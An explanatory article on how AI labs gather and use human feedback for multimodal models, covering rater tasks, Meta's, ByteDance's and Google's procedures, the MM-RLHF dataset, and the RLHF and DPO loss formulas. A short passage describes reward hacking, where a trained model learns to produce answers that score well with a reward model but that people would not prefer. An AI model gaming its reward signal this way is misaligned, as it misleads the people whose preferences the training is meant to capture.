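# How AI labs collect human feedback for multimodal models

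## What human feedback for a multimodal model consists of

A multimodal model is an AI model that handles images, video or sound as well as text. AI labs first train such models on huge amounts of data, much of it from the web. They then correct the models using human feedback, which people give by writing sample answers, choosing between outputs, marking mistakes and trying to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all relied on human feedback for models that interpret images, and some of these labs also use it for models that take audio input or generate speech or images.

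A multimodal understanding model takes in images, video or audio and answers in text. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its training data included more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video, some of it as transcripts and captions. A generation model produces images, video or audio. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes one that accepts text, images, audio and video and returns video with a soundtrack. Some models do both, but the difference matters for feedback because reviewers check an understanding model's text against a picture, while they judge the picture itself when a generation model made it.

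### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the data. The model learns to predict what comes next in a document, which gives it broad knowledge but doesn't reliably make it answer questions well. Labs call everything after pre-training "post-training". It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on examples of good answers. The next step is preference training, in which people say which of several outputs they prefer and the lab adjusts the model to produce more outputs like those.

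Labs commonly adjust the model in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the lab uses people's choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores how much people would like an output, and then trains the main model to produce outputs that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the lab trains the main model directly on the choices, without a reward model.

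This sequence took its familiar form in text-only models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions better. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits and manages such workers for AI labs). The contractors wrote example answers for an SFT dataset of about 13,000 prompts and ranked sets of four to nine outputs for a reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs.

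Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even though they were working only with text and had no images to misread. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

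OpenAI used the same method for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The only public account of the training is one paragraph in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). A system card, or model card, is a developer's public document on a model's training, testing and safety measures. OpenAI wrote that the training process "was the same" as GPT-4's, with pre-training on text and images followed by RLHF towards outputs that human trainers preferred, and cited the InstructGPT paper. The paragraph leaves out how many trainers took part and how they checked an answer against an image.

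"The same" is probably more accurate about the order of the stages than about their contents. Later in the card, OpenAI describes adding image-and-text data to post-training to make refusals more reliable, which a text model would not have needed. Its staff took harmful text requests, replaced key phrases with pictures from the web, and had people remove the substitutions that no longer made sense.

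Other labs followed the same order. *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google trained its model on example answers, then trained a reward model, and then applied RLHF. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta fine-tuned its vision model on conversations about images and then applied DPO.

### Five things people contribute

The simplest form of human feedback is an example answer. An annotator receives a photograph and writes a question about it, along with the reply a good model would give. The lab uses the result for supervised fine-tuning. Writing from scratch is slow, so Meta gave its annotators draft replies from earlier versions of the model to edit. Meta reports that this method, called model-in-the-loop annotation, improved both the volume and quality of the annotations.

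A preference comparison is a rater's choice between two or more outputs for the same prompt. (Here, "rater" means a person paid to judge outputs, and "annotator" means one paid to write or correct them.) Comparisons are useful because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. But a comparison shows only that the rater preferred one output to the others, and all of them may be wrong. Labs prefer to compare outputs from the model they are currently training, or a close relative, because each model's outputs have their own patterns. Judgments of other models' outputs are called off-policy data. Lambert considers fresh comparisons important for RLHF but concedes that the need for them is poorly documented.

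Raters can also give scores or mark particular errors. Ouyang and colleagues had raters grade each output from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether it invented facts or gave harmful advice. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open dataset for images and video in which people score every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the visual material and ethics, give their reasons, and then rank the answers. According to Lambert, most developers train on the rankings and keep the scores as supporting information. Scores still record what was wrong with the lower-ranked answer, which a ranking leaves out.

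Red teaming is adversarial feedback in which testers try to make a model misbehave, before or after release. They mostly hand over the prompts that worked, along with the bad outputs.

Finally, users give feedback when they press a thumbs-up button, pick one of two replies, or choose a favourite from several generated images. Lambert cites Midjourney as a company that fine-tunes on such choices. Users know what they wanted from their prompts, whereas paid raters have to guess, as Ouyang and colleagues noted. But a lab can't make users check an answer before they rate it.

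Models now do some of this work. *AI feedback* means rankings or scores from a model instead of a person. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, cites RLAIF-V, a system that replaces some human feedback with AI feedback to cut costs.

### Feedback that trains and feedback that measures

A rater who picks the better of two answers may be producing training data or helping the lab find out which of two models is better, and the task can look the same on screen in both cases. Labs compare models this way through side-by-side evaluation, a blind test in which raters compare two models' outputs for the same prompt, and which measures a model without changing it.

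*Gemini* separates feedback used for training from feedback used for evaluation, and uses the second to measure the effect of the first. Raters compared a Gemini model that had gone through SFT and RLHF with one that had gone through SFT alone. On image-understanding tasks, they preferred the RLHF model by 0.22, on a scale where 1.5 would mean the strongest possible preference every time. This is a modest gain from training feedback. *Gemini* does not report how many comparisons were used in the training.

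Public documents often give more detail about human evaluation than about the human feedback used in training. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for an image generator, reports raters' verdicts in two tables of Elo scores (the rating system used in chess, where a higher number means more wins). The new model scores 1073 for overall preference, against 942 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and the card gives separate results for infographics, character editing and stylization. Its only description of training feedback is the phrase "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". The Gemini Omni Flash card mentions text captions for its audio and video data but no preference data, though Google DeepMind may still have used some. Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data simply lists "human-preference data" as one ingredient. A table of human evaluations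 is therefore poor evidence of how human feedback shaped the model.

Feedback for training and feedback for evaluation can also overlap within a lab. OpenAI took prompts that red-teamers had written to test GPT-4V, had people review them, and added them to the training data. In the InstructGPT project, the same contractors supplied the training data and did the main evaluation, though they were told to prioritize helpfulness during training and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. Because a model could score well with these contractors just by learning their preferences, Ouyang and colleagues also hired people who had produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors.

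### What images, video and sound change

The first difference is that the rater has to check the answer against the image. A blind or low-vision tester of GPT-4V reported that the model "very confidently" named a menu item that was not on the menu, and a rater can't detect such a mistake from the wording alone. Some errors also take expertise to spot. OpenAI's medically trained testers found mistakes about left and right in medical scans, where the right side of the image shows the left side of the patient. A rater without that training could easily approve them.

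Annotators need time to examine images. Zhang and colleagues needed more than 50 annotators for two months, and a single image question with long answers took over eight minutes on average. Their dataset has 9,575 such questions, which make up less than a third of the collection, and going through each of them once would take nearly 1,300 hours.

Sound and video take longer to rate than text because raters can't skim a recording the way they skim a paragraph. To measure this for speech, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had one group of raters read 100 pairs of chatbot answers and another group hear them in a synthetic voice. Listeners had to play each clip to the end once before they could replay it. They averaged 136 seconds per trial, compared with 79 for readers. A video's length also sets a minimum rating time, and raters have to watch the picture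 as well as listen.

Listeners also judged the answers differently from readers. The two groups agreed on the better answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than chance, and answer length influenced listeners less than readers. Broukhim and colleagues used answers that models had written to be read, so the results might differ for answers written to be heard. But a lab that converts old text comparisons into audio takes a considerable risk if it assumes listeners would prefer the same answers.

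Human feedback also includes judgments of taste. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* reports human judgments of how well a picture matches its prompt and, separately, of its visual appeal. A rater can check the match, for example by counting the boats in the picture, but visual appeal is a matter of taste. Video and speech have many qualities of both sorts. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* lists physical plausibility and the preservation of a subject from frame to frame, which a patient viewer can check, alongside naturalness and music quality, which depend much more on the listener. When two raters disagree about a melody, it may not mean that either made a mistake, as it would if they disagreed about a question of fact.

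Photographs of people also raise privacy concerns. While testing GPT-4V, OpenAI examined how early users' requests involved images of children and guesses about strangers' health, and it trained the model to refuse to identify anyone from a picture. But blind testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, which sighted people can see for themselves. An accurate description of a face can therefore be a good answer or a breach of privacy, and the lab has to decide which before a rater can score it.

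Some of the material is unpleasant to look at. Broukhim and colleagues could screen out anything distressing before their participants heard it, but a lab that wants its model to respond properly to violent or abusive images needs somebody to view those images to judge the responses.

### Two answers about a restaurant bill

Suppose a user photographs a restaurant bill and asks what each of three friends owes. The bill shows a subtotal of €42.00, a service charge of €5.25 and a total of €47.25, with a crease through the 7. The model offers two answers. Answer A explains that the bill already includes service, gives the total as €41.25, works out €13.75 each and adds a friendly suggestion about rounding up. Answer B gives the total as €47.25, or €15.75 each, and adds nothing else.

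A hurried rater reads both answers, glances at the photograph and picks A, which sounds like the work of someone who knows restaurants. The training data records only that A beat B. One such record has little effect, but over thousands of them a reward model learns to score warm, long and confident answers highly, and the main model learns to write them whether or not it has read the digits correctly. Lambert counts the preference for longer answers among the known biases of this kind of data.

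A careful rater notices that A's total is smaller than the subtotal, zooms in, and picks B. This is the right choice, but it too is ambiguous as training data, because B was both correct and curt, and the comparison alone doesn't record which quality led the rater to choose it. If correct answers in the dataset tend to be short, the model may learn to give brief answers instead of learning to read images correctly.

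Separate scores remove most of that ambiguity. With a scheme like Zhang and colleagues', the rater can score A high for helpfulness and low for faithfulness, and point to the wrong figure as the reason. An annotator can also write a third answer that combines A's explanation with B's arithmetic, for use in supervised fine-tuning. All this takes several times as long as a hurried rater's click, and the lab may not see the benefit at once. If hurried raters also do the side-by-side evaluation, they will tend to prefer the model that learned from hurried raters, and the lab will record an improvement even though the three friends would still end up €6 short.

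## Example answers and ranked answers about images and video

Before a rater can compare two answers about an image, the lab has to choose the image, have someone write a question about it and decide which models will answer. Of the four labs, Meta has published the fullest account of these steps, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The account covers versions of Llama 3 that accept images and video, which Meta was still developing when it published the paper in July 2024.

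### Choosing images and writing conversations

Meta sorted its images into clusters of similar pictures and sampled evenly across the clusters, so that the most common kinds of image would not dominate the sample. Suppose one cluster holds 400,000 product photos and another holds 2,000 wiring diagrams. A random sample would contain about 200 product photos for every wiring diagram, while Meta's method would give annotators equal numbers of both. When Meta wanted more images of a particular kind, it started from a few examples and searched for their nearest neighbours, the images that most resembled them.

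Annotators then wrote conversations about the images, including open questions, captions and practical requests. They could start from a model's draft, and Meta regularly replaced the drafting model with a better checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) that had learned from the latest annotations. Corrections from one month improved the next month's drafts, so the job presumably shifted from writing towards checking. Meta supplied these drafts itself, whereas *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors training OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

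The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), about ByteDance's model for understanding images and video, gives another reason for starting from drafts. Checking the model's answers took people less time than writing their own, and it let ByteDance leave out material beyond the model's current ability. ByteDance expects this to reduce hallucination, meaning claims that the image doesn't support. For example, if an annotator's answer includes a tiny serial number that the model can't make out, a model trained on that answer learns to state serial numbers whether or not it can read them. However, the same filter removes hard examples, from which the model might have learned the most. ByteDance partly made up for this by adding questions that had exposed the model's weaknesses.

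ByteDance's first batch was about 13,000 examples from crowdworkers, who collected images from the internet and supplied a prompt and a response for each. ByteDance chose what the examples should cover by listing the abilities it wanted the model to have. It then added about 30,000 examples from open datasets, for which its own model wrote the answers. A language model checked those answers against the known correct ones, and a reward model picked the best of those that passed. The finished set had about 50,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them from the crowdworkers.

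For video, Meta asked annotators to write questions and answers, concentrating on questions that no single frame could answer. "Did she pour the milk before the tea?" qualifies because the answer depends on the order of events, whereas one frame is enough to answer "What colour is the cup?" Without this instruction, a model could do well on the training examples by using only one frame from each video.

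But a question can pass this test and still be impossible for the model to answer. Llama 3's video model received at most 64 frames, spaced evenly through the clip, or about one every three seconds in a three-minute video. An annotator who watched the whole clip might ask about a wink that fell between two frames. The model would then learn to answer without evidence, just as it would with the serial number. Meta doesn't say whether its annotators watched the full clips or only the frames the model would get.

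Besides human conversations, Meta's fine-tuning data included academic datasets converted into questions and answers, and examples generated without annotators. In one method, Meta took a text table and a question about it, then turned the table into an image. Near the end of training, Meta used a small, very selective set of examples. People or Meta's best models had rewritten and verified each one.

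Google's account in *Gemini* is much shorter. Google fine-tuned the first Gemini models on a mixture of text and "expert curated image-text data" for several uses. It's unclear whether the experts wrote or selected the examples, and Google doesn't name their fields. In its general description of fine-tuning data, Google says that human experts wrote some of the target answers and models wrote others, which people revised or reviewed "in some cases", so some model-written answers probably went into training without anyone reading them. The prompts came from vendors, licensed sources and synthetic methods.

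Google also balanced the image examples with text data to keep the model from getting worse at ordinary text conversation. In a side-by-side evaluation on text-only tasks, raters saw practically no difference between a model trained with the image data and one trained without it.

### Choosing between two answers

For preference comparisons about images, Meta's raters marked one of two outputs as "chosen" and the other as "rejected", and gave a rating on a seven-point scale. The outputs came from a pool of Meta's best recent models, each with different characteristics. Two answers from the same model are often nearly identical, which leaves a rater little to judge, and a varied pool makes that less likely. *Gemini* reports that the value of Google's feedback data depended greatly on the choice of prompts and on how Google sampled the candidate answers.

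Meta updated the pool of models every week. This kept the comparisons close to what the model in training would write, but it also meant that raters' work could go out of date. For example, when Meta changed the underlying pre-trained model, it dropped earlier batches of comparisons because their answers were too unlike what the new model would write.

After choosing, raters could correct mistakes in the chosen answer. Meta's reason was that "vision tasks have a low tolerance for inaccuracies". When both answers contain errors, a correction gives the lab a better answer than either original.

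Meta made correcting the chosen answer optional because it saw a trade-off between volume and quality. A rater who corrects every detail has to examine the whole image, and gets through fewer comparisons in a day. But when a chosen answer has no correction, the rater may have checked it and found nothing wrong, or may not have checked it. The lab can't tell which unless it also records which answers the rater checked.

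The text-only version of Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training, and Meta collected new comparisons and example answers in each. Annotators held conversations with the models that averaged nearly four turns, and compared two answers at every turn. The two answers came from different models, which might have different strengths. For instance, Meta trained a separate version for code and used it to collect annotations on programming. As the models improved, Meta made the prompts more complex and aimed them at areas where the models still lagged. It also reviewed the annotations and gave the annotators feedback.

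Text annotators rated the strength of each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels, which excluded weak preferences. The text scale had no option for a tie. The image raters' seven-point scale had a midpoint, which may have let them call two answers equal, but Meta doesn't define the seven points. It also doesn't say whether it discarded weak preferences about images.

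Text annotators edited the chosen answer to improve it further, either by rewriting it themselves or by telling the model what to change, whereas image raters edited to remove inaccuracies. People also wrote fewer of the example answers for text. For prompts that annotators supplied, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers and used a reward model to pick one for fine-tuning. For images, annotators wrote or edited many of the conversations themselves.

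### One photograph from sampling to ranking

This invented example follows Meta's steps. A photograph of a bus timetable behind scratched plastic belongs to a cluster of images showing street signs and public notices. The photograph is selected when images are sampled evenly across clusters, and an annotator opens it next to a draft conversation generated by the current model checkpoint. The draft contains a question about the time of the first weekday bus and the answer 06:15. The annotator finds 06:05 on the timetable, corrects the draft and adds a follow-up question about the fare. The conversation then goes into the supervised fine-tuning data.

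Some weeks later, the same photograph appears in a preference comparison. Meta doesn't say where the images for its comparisons came from, so this reuse is an assumption. The prompt asks when the last bus leaves for the harbour on a Sunday and when it arrives. Two models from that week's pool reply. The first gives the times from the Saturday column, 22:10 and 22:23, in a friendly sentence that ends by wishing the user a pleasant trip. The second uses the Sunday column but misreads the arrival time.

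The rater traces the columns, chooses the second answer and gives it a strong rating. The rater then notices the wrong arrival time and corrects it. Meta's reward model can now learn from three ranked answers:

1. Edited: "The last Sunday bus leaves at 21:40 and reaches the harbour at 21:53."
2. Chosen: "The last Sunday bus leaves at 21:40 and reaches the harbour at 21:58."
3. Rejected: "The last Sunday bus leaves at 22:10 and gets to the harbour at 22:23. Have a lovely trip!"

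The edited, chosen and rejected answers make three pairs, some more informative than others. The chosen and rejected answers differ in their figures, length and tone, so a reward model might learn from them to penalize good wishes. The edited and chosen answers differ by a single digit, so only the timetable can explain why one ranks above the other. Over thousands of such pairs, the easiest way for a reward model to get the order right is to use the image.

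### Comparing more answers and recording the reasons

ByteDance's raters compared several answers to each prompt instead of two, using a five-point rating system. ByteDance sampled the answers from its best in-house models and balanced the prompts across the abilities it wanted to train. Before raters saw the answers, software filtered them for variety by comparing their wording and meaning, and balanced their lengths. Balancing the lengths should weaken raters' habit of preferring the longer answer.

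Besides ranking the answers, raters picked the one that would need the least editing to correct or improve. ByteDance says that this makes up for the limited variety of the sampled answers. That only makes sense if someone then edits the chosen answer, which *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* doesn't explicitly say. The easiest answer to fix is not necessarily the most useful one as it stands. For example, an excellent answer with one wrong digit may be quicker to fix than a correct answer that lacks detail. Raters also marked problems such as hallucinations and explained them in detail.

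ByteDance had its latest reward model rank the answers before the raters did, and the raters used this order as initial guidance. ByteDance says this sped up the work and made the judgments more consistent and objective. The gain in speed is plausible, but the consistency is harder to interpret, because raters who accept the suggested order will agree with one another even when the order is wrong. The next reward model would then learn the earlier model's mistakes as if they were human preferences. ByteDance doesn't report how often raters changed the order.

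Zhang and colleagues describe how they collected their open dataset, MM-RLHF, in more detail than either company gives. They started with more than 10 million samples, mostly from existing open datasets, and cut them to about 30,000 questions. Of the original image questions, 84% needed a short answer, 12% needed a long one and 4% were multiple-choice. The researchers changed the mix to 50% short, 40% long and 10% multiple-choice so that the dataset would better test description and conversation.

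Like Meta, they then sampled across clusters. They formed 100 clusters using CLIP, a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers and gives similar pictures similar lists. They then drew questions at random from each cluster. They kept questions with identical wording, because "What is happening here?" is a different question for each picture. For videos, they clustered by only the first frame, so two clips that open on the same kitchen would count as similar even if one shows a cooking lesson and the other a fire. Meta's rule about single frames guards against this kind of shortcut, but Meta applied it to writing questions, not to choosing clips. The final dataset has 29,997 questions, including 4,235 about videos and 1,999 about safety.

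GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OV-72B, answered the image and safety questions. Three models answered the video questions. Since a full ranking of four answers contains six pairs, about 30,000 questions yielded more than 120,000 comparisons. Anyone who trains a different model on the dataset is using off-policy data, which Meta tried to limit with its weekly updates.

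The annotators gave each answer one of five grades on each criterion. To grade faithfulness, they checked whether the answer correctly described objects, the relations between them, and attributes such as colour and size. The lowest grade was "severely inaccurate" and the highest "highly accurate". Eight experts in multimodal research supported the annotators and checked samples of their work, and the annotators redid the poor ones.

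A comparison without a winner is of little use in preference training, so annotators broke ties by adding an answer. When all the answers to a question were equally bad, they wrote a correct one. When several were equally good, they made a worse version by adding a deliberate mistake. Some of the questions were faulty. One geometry problem asked for the length of a side without giving enough information to work it out, and two of the models tried to solve it anyway. Unlike raters who can only pick one of two answers, annotators could point out the missing information in their rankings, and for other faulty questions they rejected every model's answer and wrote a better one.

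| | Llama 3, text | Llama 3, vision | Seed1.5-VL | MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per prompt | Two | Two | Several | Four for images, three for videos |
| Source of the answers | Meta's own models, new after each round | Pool of Meta's recent models, updated weekly | ByteDance's best in-house models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models |
| Rating | Four levels of preference | Seven-point scale | Five-point scale | Five grades on each criterion, then a ranking |
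| Human rewriting | Improves the chosen answer | Optional, corrects the chosen answer | Rater picks the answer that needs least editing | New answer if all are poor, added mistake if all are good |
| Written explanation | None described | None described | Yes, for marked problems | Yes, for grades and ranking |

The procedures on the right of the table collect more information per question but take longer. Meta was reluctant to require even a correction, and a lab that replaces its comparisons every few weeks has good reason to keep each one quick. An open dataset has to stay useful for much longer, so the extra minutes spent on reasons and grades are easier to justify.

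### Adding mistakes on purpose

Zhang and colleagues' annotators added mistakes by hand, but Meta also added them automatically. A language model made a subtle change to a good answer from the fine-tuning data, such as swapping one object for another or breaking a calculation. The original became the chosen answer and the altered copy the rejected one, without a rater. Meta also changed numbers and other image details in answers to create more wrong answers for its reward model, so that the model would base its scores on what the image contains. For the timetable, this might mean changing 21:40 to 21:20.

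ByteDance decided against this method, citing several studies in which such data failed to generalize because the reward model learned to tell edited text from original text. If each added error is one slightly odd word in an otherwise fluent sentence, a reward model can find it without using the picture. It will then do poorly on models' own mistakes, which can fit their sentences perfectly. ByteDance instead took questions with known answers and had a model respond to each several times. It ranked correct answers first, then wrong answers in the required format, then wrong answers that ignored the format. All the errors in this data are ones a model made itself, but the method only works for questions with a definite answer.

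The objection is most serious when one model adds all the errors, since they will probably follow a recognizable pattern. Dozens of annotators should produce more varied errors, although people who insert errors all day may also fall into habits. Human corrections carry a related risk because the edited answer always ranks first in Meta's data, so a reward model could learn to favour signs of human editing. A rewritten paragraph might contain many more of these signs than a one-digit correction. Meta didn't report a test of whether its reward model had learned to favour them.

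### Demonstrating tasks on a screen

Example answers can also be actions. A model that operates a computer takes a screenshot as input and returns an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing a word. The computer carries out the action, and the model receives a new screenshot and returns the next action. To create training data, a person completes a task while software records the screen and each action. Each recorded step is like an annotated image, with the screenshot as the question and the person's action as the answer.

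OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early model that could use a web browser to do tasks such as ordering groceries or buying tickets. Part of its training data came from human trainers who "demonstrated how to solve tasks on a computer". OpenAI doesn't say how many trainers there were, which tasks they performed or how it recorded the demonstrations.

According to the card, supervised learning taught the model to read screens and click accurately, and reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and cope with unexpected events. This division makes sense because a skilled person who books a ticket makes few mistakes, so a recording of the booking contains few examples of how to recover from one. A model that practises the task itself will make many mistakes and can learn to recover from them.

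Ordinary demonstrations also lack examples of stopping to ask for permission, because people don't need permission to buy something for themselves. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five were potentially severe or hard to undo, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI reduced the risk mainly by having the model ask for confirmation before such actions. When it later moved Operator to its o3 model, OpenAI added training data to teach the model when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse.

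ByteDance collected more elaborate screen data for pre-training Seed1.5-VL. Automated tools and people gathered screenshots from websites, apps and desktop programs, along with the position, type and text of each button or menu. For longer tasks, ByteDance recorded each step with an observation, a thought and an action. The thought is useful because a click alone doesn't reveal its purpose. Someone who opens a settings menu may be looking for the privacy options or may have meant to click the button next to it. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* doesn't specify whether people or models wrote the thoughts.

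Meta tried to collect screen recordings from its own employees, but most of the details come from press reports. Roytburg (2026), citing Reuters, wrote in April that Meta was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training. An internal memo said employees could improve Meta's models "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). Meta said its models needed "real examples of how people actually use them" if it was to build agents that use computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*).

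In the demonstrations that OpenAI describes, a trainer performs an assigned task, so the lab knows the goal and when the task ends. Recordings of ordinary work include interruptions, abandoned searches and overlapping tasks, so a person or model has to work out which clicks belong to the same task and whether the task was completed. These recordings also show how people work when they aren't demonstrating, including shortcuts that a trainer might not think to show.

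The recordings can also capture anything else on the screen. Meta promised safeguards for sensitive content and said it wouldn't use the data in performance reviews, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. After more than 1,500 workers signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, Toohey reported in June. Later that month, Meta paused the whole programme because sensitive data had been left exposed, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described it as suspended. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of whether Meta ever trained a model on the recordings.

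## From rankings to training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce an error called the loss. To train on rankings, a lab needs a formula that converts "this answer beat that one" into a loss. In both RLHF and DPO, the loss falls as a model gets better at telling the chosen answer from the rejected one, whether or not it uses the image to do so.

### Scoring answers with a reward model

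Reward models usually learn through the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

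To build a reward model, a lab typically takes a pre-trained model and replaces the part that predicts words with one that returns a single number. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$$

If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose B, which had a predicted probability of 31%, the loss is 1.17. Training then raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, with larger corrections when the model's prediction was more wrong.

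The reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, and RLHF uses those scores to train the main model. The main model may learn to write answers that score well but that people wouldn't prefer, a problem called reward hacking. To limit this, labs often subtract a penalty that grows as the main model moves away from its starting point. They can also keep updating the reward model. *Gemini* describes a cycle in which reinforcement learning tests the limits of the reward model and Google improves it with new data.

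### Training directly on the choices

DPO leaves out the separate reward model. Zhang and colleagues give its loss as

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

- $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, given the image and the question.
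- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability according to a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before DPO began.
- $\beta$ sets how much a change in these probabilities counts.
- $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a gap into a probability.

In effect, an answer's score is how much more likely it has become since training began. At the start nothing has changed, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer then becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket comes to 1.39. With β at 0.1, the starting value that Zhang and colleagues used, the gap is 0.14 and the loss falls only to 0.63.

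To reach the gap of 0.8 from the earlier example, the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's would have to rise by a factor of about 3,000. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so in a 100-word answer, each word would need to become only about 8% more likely. A larger β gives a stronger push at first, but the push fades before the model has moved as far from the reference model.

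Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 because it considered more complex reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale. But DPO learns only from answers already in the dataset, while reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes, so out-of-date comparisons are a particular problem for DPO.

### How Meta trained Llama 3's vision model

Meta used DPO but also trained a vision reward model, partly to select answers for further fine-tuning. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta built this reward model from two existing models. The language layers came from the text reward model. The image encoder and the layers connecting it to the language layers came from the fine-tuned vision model.

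Meta froze the reward model's language layers, leaving their parameters unchanged, and trained only the image parts. This generally made the model more accurate, especially at judging knowledge or language quality. Without the freeze, training on image comparisons could have overwritten what the model had learned from text.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 produce the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, and all the scores can drift upwards together. To discourage this, Meta also added a penalty based on the square of the scores, averaged over each batch. The average square is below 1 for the low pair and above 10,000 for the high pair. Stable scores are useful when a lab compares answers to different prompts, as Meta did when it treated text examples in the top quarter of scores as high quality.

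A reward model whose language layers are already trained can score prose well from the start, so it might make little use of the image. Meta used answers with altered numbers and image details to prevent this.

For DPO, Meta dropped out-of-date comparisons, since making an answer less likely has little value if the current model would never have written it. Meta also updated the reference model at intervals, using a moving average of the model in training. With a fixed reference, a comparison has less and less effect once the model has moved far enough in the right direction. As the reference catches up, the gap in the loss shrinks and the same comparison can have more effect again. Meta found that this helped the model learn more from the data and improved its results in human evaluations, but it presumably also weakens the tie to the original model.

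In the last step, which it calls quality tuning, Meta trained the model on the small set of rewritten and verified answers. The model already had the necessary abilities, and this step addressed the style and polish of its answers. Meta reports significantly better human evaluations and no loss on benchmarks, provided that the set covered many tasks and training stopped early enough. To avoid losing abilities, it chose among the resulting checkpoints by benchmark results alone.

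### How much preference training helped

Meta says that in every round, the vision model trained with DPO "consistently" beat its SFT starting point in human evaluations. It doesn't say by how much, or how many comparisons it ran. The claim supports using DPO but doesn't show whether the gain justified the cost of collecting the rankings.

For the first Gemini models, Google reported a side-by-side gain of 0.223 (±0.06) on image tasks from adding RLHF to SFT. In a test on coding prompts, a score of 0.19 separated a Gemini model from the September 2023 version of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that RLHF made a difference users could notice. The near-zero result for text, +0.01 (±0.01), came from adding image examples, not from RLHF.

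Supervised fine-tuning also produced gains that had more to do with how the model presented its answers than with how well it interpreted images. In a version of Gemini Ultra for developers, it raised accuracy on questions about science diagrams from 76.6% to 79.5%, but left accuracy on questions about charts at 80.8%. Google thinks the gains most likely came from following instructions better, so that the answers matched the style of the benchmark's reference answers.

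Zhang and colleagues report much more detail. They trained three small open models on their human rankings, using a form of DPO that gives more weight to clear preferences. A reward model estimates the gap in quality between the two answers, and DPO's β parameter rises with that gap up to a fixed limit. The table shows results for the largest model, LLaVA-OV-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Before | After |
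|---|---|---|
| Conversation about images (LLaVA-Wild, all questions) | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| Win rate against other models (WildVision) | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| Questions about charts (ChartQA) | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| Quality of answers to questions that invite hallucination (MMHal) | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| Hallucination rate on the same questions (MMHal, lower is better) | 38.5% | 38.5% |
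| Video questions without captions (Video-MME) | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| High-resolution images, English (MME-RealWorld) | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| Unsafe behaviour, average (lower is better) | 40.2% | 13.9% |

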